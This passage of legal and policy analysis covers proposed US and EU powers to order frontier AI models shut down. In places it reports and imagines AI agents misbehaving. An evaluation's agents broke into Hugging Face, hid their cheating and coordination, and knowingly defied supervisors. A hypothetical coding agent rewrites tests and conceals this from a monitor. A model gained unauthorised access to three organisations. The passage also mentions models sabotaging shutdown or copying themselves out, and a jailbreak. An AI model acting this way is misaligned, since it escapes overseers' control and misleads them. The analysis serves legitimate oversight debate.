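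At a hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because is-informed letters don't follow the procedure for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This is a fair account of how the letters usually work, but it does not fully answer the members' question about the separate power over emerging technologies. Kessler also said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments.

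The centre's view of Fable 5 complicates that defence. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached this view only after the order, and even strong safeguards can be too weak for a very dangerous model. But without a published assessment, nobody outside the government can check whether the evidence supported the order when Lutnick signed it.

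The free-speech objection is that American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, so a control on a widely used model may need a stronger justification than a control on machine tools. The export rules partly reflect this concern by exempting software that has been widely distributed. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on that exemption.

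The other part is retaliation: the government may not punish a company for its views, even by using a power it lawfully has. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the administration has repeatedly singled out Anthropic because it resisted military demands. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's own break with the company. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That case concerned the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, not the export order, which a different department issued under a different law.

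Some evidence weighs against the retaliation theory. An official told Axios that other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would also have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, faced a similar restriction when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, although the government had requested this rather than ordered it.

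### A large power with no standard

Rozenshtein's main criticism would still apply even if the department were right on every doubtful legal point. An official could then block foreigners, and in practice everyone, from using a model by writing one letter, with no rule on how dangerous the model must be, what proof the official needs or when the restriction must end. He calls such a letter a "standardless export letter" and argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the process. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that try to do this.

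Anthropic wrote in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description. It held this position before the order. Rozenshtein quotes an essay from earlier that month in which Amodei called for a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism. It is easier for a company to support such a power in general than to accept its use against its own product, but Anthropic can consistently support the power and oppose this order if its objection is really to the process.

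At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. When a member asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't. That threat means the scheme is not wholly voluntary, and one person told Axios that it was already "a de-facto licensing regime". It also makes the lack of a standard more important, because companies may do whatever officials ask to avoid a letter.

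A better argument for flexibility is that nobody knew in advance what a model like Mythos 5 could do, so a precise rule might have missed the danger. But a flexible standard can still be public. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category in its control list to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered.

Anthropic has proposed part of a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score low on the first measure. On 12 June, arguing over such a score might have been more useful to both sides than arguing over whether Anthropic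 was taking the matter seriously. The proposal would not settle how high a score justifies a shutdown, and the companies that drafted it have an interest in the answer.

### Speed, compliance and side effects

Access ended less than five hours after the letter and little more than a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Undoing the order took eighteen days. Officials who act on weak evidence in an afternoon may therefore cause weeks of disruption, even if both sides want a quick settlement.

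Anthropic ignored a 90-minute deadline given by telephone, then obeyed a letter that it thought was mistaken, presumably because the letter had legal force. In it, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and would not have wanted to do so while openly defying the government.

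Many of the people who lost access had no connection with the threat. Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing the models and had to stop, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Plaintiffs seeking an urgent order tend to use such language, but a small company that has built its product on one model may well be in serious trouble without it. British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline, according to Maldonado. Security staff who were using the models to repair software also lost a defensive tool.

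Maldonado expects careful customers to spread their work over several suppliers, and foreign customers to consider Chinese open-weight models, which US officials cannot withdraw. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, saw something similar happen with satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls lead buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives, that weak controls let the technology reach adversaries, and that no choice avoids both problems. Eighteen days is too short to show how many customers Anthropic's models permanently lost.

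The order might also discourage companies from reporting flaws. Amazon told the developer about a weakness it had found, and within days the product was offline. Maldonado warns that companies may share less about vulnerabilities if doing so leads to a recall. She would have preferred the usual procedure for software flaws, in which the finder reports the problem confidentially, the company gets a fixed time to repair it, and officials intervene only if the repair fails.

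The shutdown depended on Anthropic's willingness to stop its own models. Lutnick's letter went to the company, and its staff cut off the users. If they had refused, the government would have had to prosecute, seek an injunction or turn to the cloud companies that also offered the models, and June's timetable is no guide to how long that would have taken. The models did not resist the shutdown either. Officials cited the danger of people misusing Fable 5, which Anthropic could end by cutting off their access. Cutting off customers would not stop a model that had already copied itself to servers outside the company's control.

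## What shutdown powers has the US Congress been asked to create?

Since the summer of 2026, members of Congress have proposed several laws that would let officials order a company to shut down an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), now before the House, deals with shutdown most directly. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The proposals differ mainly in whether officials may act before anything has gone wrong and whether they need a judge's approval first.

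### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Lieu's bill applies to an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same dollar figure but counted only training. The word "developed" in Lieu's bill may also include the experiments and failed runs before the final training run.

A company has duties under the bill only if it meets three conditions. It must run such a model or a product that contains one, and it must offer the model to third parties through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year.

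If Marlow spent $300 million on computing for its model and earned $2 billion from it last year, it is covered. Any of the two thousand firms that build on the model could also be covered if its own product earned enough. The hospital chain would not be covered, because it uses the model but doesn't offer it to anyone else.

The revenue condition is unclear for new models. If Marlow releases its successor model in January, it will have earned nothing from that model the year before. So if "such technology" means the particular model, Marlow would have no duties over it until the following January. Under that reading, the bill would not cover new models in the months when people know least about them, and would not have covered Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Lieu is very unlikely to have wanted that, and a court might well read "such technology" as covered models in general. Marlow's income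 from its current model would then bring the successor under the bill too.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, such as the burden on small businesses and how a company makes its weights available, but does not limit how far an update may depart from the original wording. The department could use these updates to close gaps like the one above, though a later secretary could also use them to create new gaps.

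### What a company would have to be able to do

Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and "shut down" the technology. The bill does not define "shut down", though engineers would need a definition to build that capability. Because the bill lists stopping inference separately, shutting down presumably means something more, and might include halting training, as it did in SB 1047. The department would also publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, but these are due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rules.

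A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. Fifteen days is a long time for a bill about emergencies, and officials might well learn of an incident from the news before the company reports it.

### The four kinds of covered incident

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

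- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it;
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

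The bill's examples of the last kind include a model that, without authorisation, changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights.

Only the second kind has a threshold of harm. Officials would have to wait for an incident, but it would not have to be serious. Suppose one of Marlow's customers tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests and leaves this out of the log that a monitor reads. The agent has concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, so the bill, read literally, would let the secretary issue an order. A separate requirement prevents a shutdown in such a case, because the action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

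The bill is less clear about human misuse. If a criminal uses Marlow's model to attack a power grid and causes $200 million of damage, the model has done what its user wanted. The bill requires the conduct to be unintended by "a developer or operator", but does not define an operator. A lawyer for Marlow could argue that the criminal was operating the model and intended the damage. The government would reply that Marlow did not intend it, and that this is enough because the bill says "or". I think most judges would side with the government.

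### Who would decide, and what an order would contain

The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the agency would also write the detailed rules. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not entitle the company to see the evidence or receive written reasons. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

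An order "may include" any of the four actions that companies must be able to take. That wording leaves room for other actions, perhaps including a halt to training. The company would have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own records.

The duty to preserve the model's weights and telemetry would begin only with the order. If Marlow took the full 15 days to report an incident and routinely deleted its logs after a week, some of the most useful records might already be gone. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and lists no conditions under which the secretary must lift it.

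### Forty-eight hours, five days, sixty days

Suppose Marlow receives an order at noon on a Monday. It has until noon on Wednesday to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer. If the secretary has not answered by noon the next Monday, the petition counts as refused under the bill.

Marlow would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. The bill does not clearly require Marlow to petition the secretary first, so it could probably go to court on the Monday afternoon. Federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they hear a case, and the bill does not take that power away. But the judges would have little to examine if the secretary had written down only a conclusion. Only the company can use this route under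 the bill, so a customer in Legion LegalTech's position, which sued over the June export order, would need another way to challenge the shutdown.

### The fines

A company that broke the rules, for instance by having no working off switch, could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The secretary would have to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty.

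For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of fines at the higher rate would equal a year's income from the model. A larger company might find it cheaper to disobey. If Marlow earned $20 billion a year, it could pay the maximum fine out of its daily income of about $55 million. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, and ignoring a judge is riskier than paying a fine. The bill contains no criminal penalties of its own.

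It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a faulty report, but the clause applies to the whole bill, including emergency orders. If Marlow received an order and found that its switch did not work, it could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch.

### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

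In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced break-ins to measure their hacking ability.

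Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the thousand or more agents involved were looking for the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions.

The bill's sponsors wrote that it addresses the problems this breach caused (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain why the text fits the breach so badly.

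The main difficulty is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet, and that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. OpenAI could answer that the agents were working on the test assignment the whole time, and that "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, doesn't have to take place in a controlled environment. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but OpenAI's is not frivolous.

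If the government won that argument, it would still have to show that one of the four kinds of incident had occurred. Concealment looks the easiest to show, since the agents tried to hide what they were doing, but officials would have to show that the agents hid it from a monitoring mechanism. Loss of control is also plausible, because OpenAI had told the models to pursue break-ins but did not intend them to break into another company.

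The bill may not reach unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model that OpenAI had kept in house. A company that offers its models to nobody is exempt, however dangerous its work. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it sells other models and so clearly qualifies as a covered company. The requirement to offer a model to outsiders is in the bill's definition of the company, not its definition of the technology, so a court could hold that the bill covers all of a covered company's large models. A narrower reading, which follows the words "such technology" more closely, would cover each model only once outsiders can use it. Under that reading, an order could have reached the released GPT model but not the unreleased one.

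A company could use both gaps to avoid the emergency power. Marlow might keep its strongest model for its own staff and describe much of their work with it as evaluation. Lieu could close them by covering internal use and ending the testing exception when a model leaves its test environment.

### A jailbreak that has hurt nobody

The sponsors also cite the case of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act were in force and a partner showed officials how to bypass the safeguards on Marlow's model. With the right prompts, the model writes code that exploits a software flaw, but nobody has used it in an attack.

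The model has not sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hidden anything, and there has been no death or damage. An official might argue that it was pursuing a goal Marlow did not intend, which would count as loss of control, but it was only answering its user, and the user, not the model, got round the restrictions. If researchers found the jailbreak by red-teaming, the testing exception would also apply. On the most natural reading, therefore, the secretary could not order a shutdown, even if the next person to find the jailbreak was likely to be a criminal.

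The rules might still help before any harm occurred, because they must require Marlow to be able to suspend a use pattern that the secretary has identified as posing a risk of a covered incident. It is unclear whether Marlow would then have to suspend it, since the bill requires the ability but does not separately create a duty to use it. The emergency power is the bill's only express power to give orders.

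If Marlow refused, the Commerce Department could send it another export letter, since Lieu's bill does not change the export laws. So the bill would not replace the improvised power that its sponsors call awkward, and it would give officials no better option in a case like June's.

### The FRONTIER Act: orders before the harm

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill numbered H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a risk. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. Most of it concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, but one section would create an emergency power.

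The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type. The model would have to

- give help with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available,
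- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The power applies to any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if the developer has sold nothing. It covers development and internal use, with no general exception for testing. After the Hugging Face breach, the secretary could therefore have suspended OpenAI's internal use of both models, assuming they were large enough, by finding that another escape threatened harm on that scale. It is unclear whether the evidence would have supported such a finding.

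In the jailbreak case, Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. If that is right, the help was publicly available and would not count. An official who feared a more serious jailbreak would need evidence that one was impending.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. If Marlow received the order on 1 March, it would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waited until then, the secretary would have to decide by 10 April. At the hearing, the secretary would have to give Marlow the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April. To keep the restrictions, the secretary would have to issue a final order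 by then, with a written finding of facts and reasons. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

No court may suspend the provisional order until there is a final one, unless the company claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. In our example, Marlow could be offline for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Lieu's bill is more favorable to companies on this point because it lets them go to court at once, although the FRONTIER Act gives them far more grounds for a challenge. The federal district court in Washington would review a final order and could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

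An order must also state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once the company has met them or the risk has passed. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

The section would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is meant to stop officials from stretching other statutes for that purpose, but whether it applies depends on the reason they give. Secretary Lutnick justified the June letter by the danger of foreign military intelligence services using the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that it was not about catastrophic risk.

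### State laws under the FRONTIER Act

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets.

Shutdown is not one of the three areas, so California could probably still require companies to have a shutdown switch. It could probably also give its own officials power to order an emergency halt, as Governor Newsom's recommendations propose. But the state also wants outsiders to verify that companies' shutdown procedures work, and the auditing clause would probably block that.

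The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revision that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. No text of the revision was available at the end of November.

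### Blocking a release, or going to court first

In the Senate, the majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

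A power to block a release could not shut down a model that is already running, unless the final text also covers withdrawal. In September the negotiators had not published any text or agreed on how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests.

Anthropic has also circulated a bill, the confidential text of which Politico published on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Lieu's and Obernolte's bills, the government could switch the model off, and the company would have to get the order overturned.

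Requiring the government to go to court first would protect a developer from an order like June's, for which officials have still published no technical evidence. But a court case would take time, and the developer would hold much of the evidence the government needed. Safety advocates called this bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. This bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

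### A pause without an emergency

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, H.R. 10538, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence without first requiring an incident or a risk finding. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or one that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

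The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as an ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

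Unlike the other proposals, this one would make it unlawful to train Marlow's successor model until officials gave permission, so they would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. That avoids most of the problems of speed and evidence. The main difficulty would be the definitions, because many current models can deceive people in some circumstances and the department would have to decide how much deception was too much.

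In an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose that the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas Lieu's bill would preserve the weights. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that industry employees, including OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, support the Sanders-Casar bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backs Lieu's bill, wanted a "more measured approach".

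### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Effect on state law | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | None stated | Exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from state and local open-records laws; no clause overriding state AI laws | In the House Homeland Security Committee, late November |
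| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | In House committees; Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November |
| Senate draft | Government judges a model unsafe to release | Not settled | Not settled | Would override state AI laws | Unpublished in mid-September |
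| Anthropic's bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Government must show the risk to the court | Would override some state laws | Leaked on 16 October; Anthropic promised to revise it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Superintelligence, or advanced AI without permission | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | None needed for the initial pause | None in the sponsors' early summary | Introduced in September; not passed |

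### What could pass, and when

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress starts expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that the bill was a common-sense idea and that there was time to pass it.

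The bill has only about a month to get through committee, pass both chambers and be signed by the president. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that when the Associated Press canvassed Congress in September, members of both parties expected no AI bill to move. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was then planning a Senate bill to require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, so the idea has some Republican support in both chambers.

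Lieu's chances improve in January, when House Democrats take over the majority. On 18 November they elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. He accepts that a federal law could displace state ones but has said he would reject a bill that sets federal standards as a ceiling, which counts against the FRONTIER Act as introduced. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

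The Sanders-Casar bill has gained attention since the elections, though Wilkins (2026) doubts in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* whether moderate Democrats will support it. Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes in both chambers to override a veto.

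## What can European Union authorities order?

European Union authorities can make a company withdraw an AI product from the European market, though they have stronger powers over applications than over the models inside them. Most of these powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. No authority is known to have used the Act to take a model offline. Italy's data-protection authority has gone further under privacy law, acting against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025.

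### Models and systems

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many applications. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* includes both definitions. Marlow's model is general-purpose. Its website is an AI system, and so is each product the two thousand firms have built on the model.

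The Act places its heaviest duties for models on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole authority over general-purpose models and exercises it through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of products in each member state, supervise most AI systems. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, gave the AI Office exclusive authority over systems made by the same company or group as their underlying model, and over systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and products such as medical devices.

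The AI Office would supervise Marlow's model and website, and national authorities would supervise most of what the two thousand firms have built. National authorities would also supervise the hospital version if it counts as a medical device, even if Marlow made it.

### The Commission's route for a model

The Commission's powers over models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. It still prefers to start with informal talks, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission statement. If those are not enough, it can use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, as amended.

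Under *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It may do this if the documents don't show whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows testers to demand the weights and as much access as the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the testers' activity, because Marlow could otherwise see which questions they asked and fix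 only those answers.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, so on a literal reading the Commission could request withdrawal without testing the model. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and withdrawal is the most drastic of the three.

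The provider can try to avoid this by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available. Recall means getting a system back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal of Marlow's model would at least stop new sales in Europe, and a recall would also cut off existing European customers. The difference is less clear for a model that runs on the provider's servers, because the Commission could argue that Marlow supplies it anew every day. Neither measure would stop Marlow from running the model for Americans or training its successor.

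### What "request" means

A request under Article 93 is binding in practice because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission cannot switch the model off itself, and Article 101 gives it no clear power to impose daily penalties on a provider that refuses to comply. The article mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but it authorises only fines. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. Such a company might find it cheaper to pay than to leave the European market for a year. The Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse, but each fine would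 need its own procedure.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The provider can also see the Commission's file, but only the provider's outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The provider also has rights before the Commission requests a withdrawal. The AI Act takes these from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on product checks. The Commission must give exact reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear from the provider afterwards. The provider could probably challenge the request in the EU's General Court, since a measure backed by a fine has legal effects. The model would have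 to stay off the market during the case unless a judge granted a stay.

### How fast could the Commission act?

The full route would take months. If officials became worried about Marlow's model today, they would have to wait for its documents, consult the board, arrange access, run their tests and hear from the company before requesting a withdrawal. If Marlow refused, they could not fine it for at least three more weeks.

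The procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, added a faster option. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The rules set no maximum duration for these measures and no minimum notice, so an order could in principle come within a day or two.

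This power may not survive a legal challenge. The Act lets the Commission write rules on how to conduct evaluations and on the procedure for fines, but it does not mention interim measures against models. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, does include a power to order interim measures. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft rules as creating no new substantive obligations. An order to keep a model off the market is hard to describe as mere procedure, so a company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislators had not granted.

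The penalty for disobeying an interim measure is also unclear, because Article 101 covers failure to carry out measures requested under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim ones. The Commission could avoid this problem by sending an urgent Article 93 request instead, or by fining the company for the underlying infringement. The interim power also requires an infringement, so it would not apply if Marlow had done everything the Act requires and its model turned out to be dangerous anyway. However, Marlow's duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that officials could often find a breach.

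### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some questions concerned security and safety, and others concerned copyright.

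On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". In extreme cases, he added, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). This overstates the Commission's power under Article 93, because the provider would have to carry out the recall.

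The Commission also asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It asked after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November, three months after its first letters, it was still asking how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It has announced no evaluation or request for withdrawal. Several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to back every further step, up to removal from the market.

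Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers a model it was only testing. The Commission could answer that the other model was already on the market, and that a provider must reduce such a model's risks even when using it internally. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, the Commission could not act against a dangerous model until a company released it.

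### Withdrawing a system

National authorities have firmer powers over systems. Under Article 79, an authority that suspects that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority chooses. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or withdraws the system in its country. Unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and other countries' authorities must also take appropriate action.

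The AI Office has similar powers over systems such as Marlow's website. It can order Marlow to comply, withdraw the system or recall it, after notifying the national authorities concerned. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, which would be about €2.7 million a day for the company with €20 billion in annual turnover. A national authority that thinks the website is dangerous can no longer order its withdrawal under the Act. It has to ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

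The AI Office might therefore find it easier to stop Marlow's website than its model. But it would normally need to find that the website breaks a rule for AI systems, and few of those rules deal with the dangers people fear from frontier models. At present they mainly ban certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, and require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A website that helps hackers might not break any of them. Withdrawing the website would also leave the model available to the two thousand firms.

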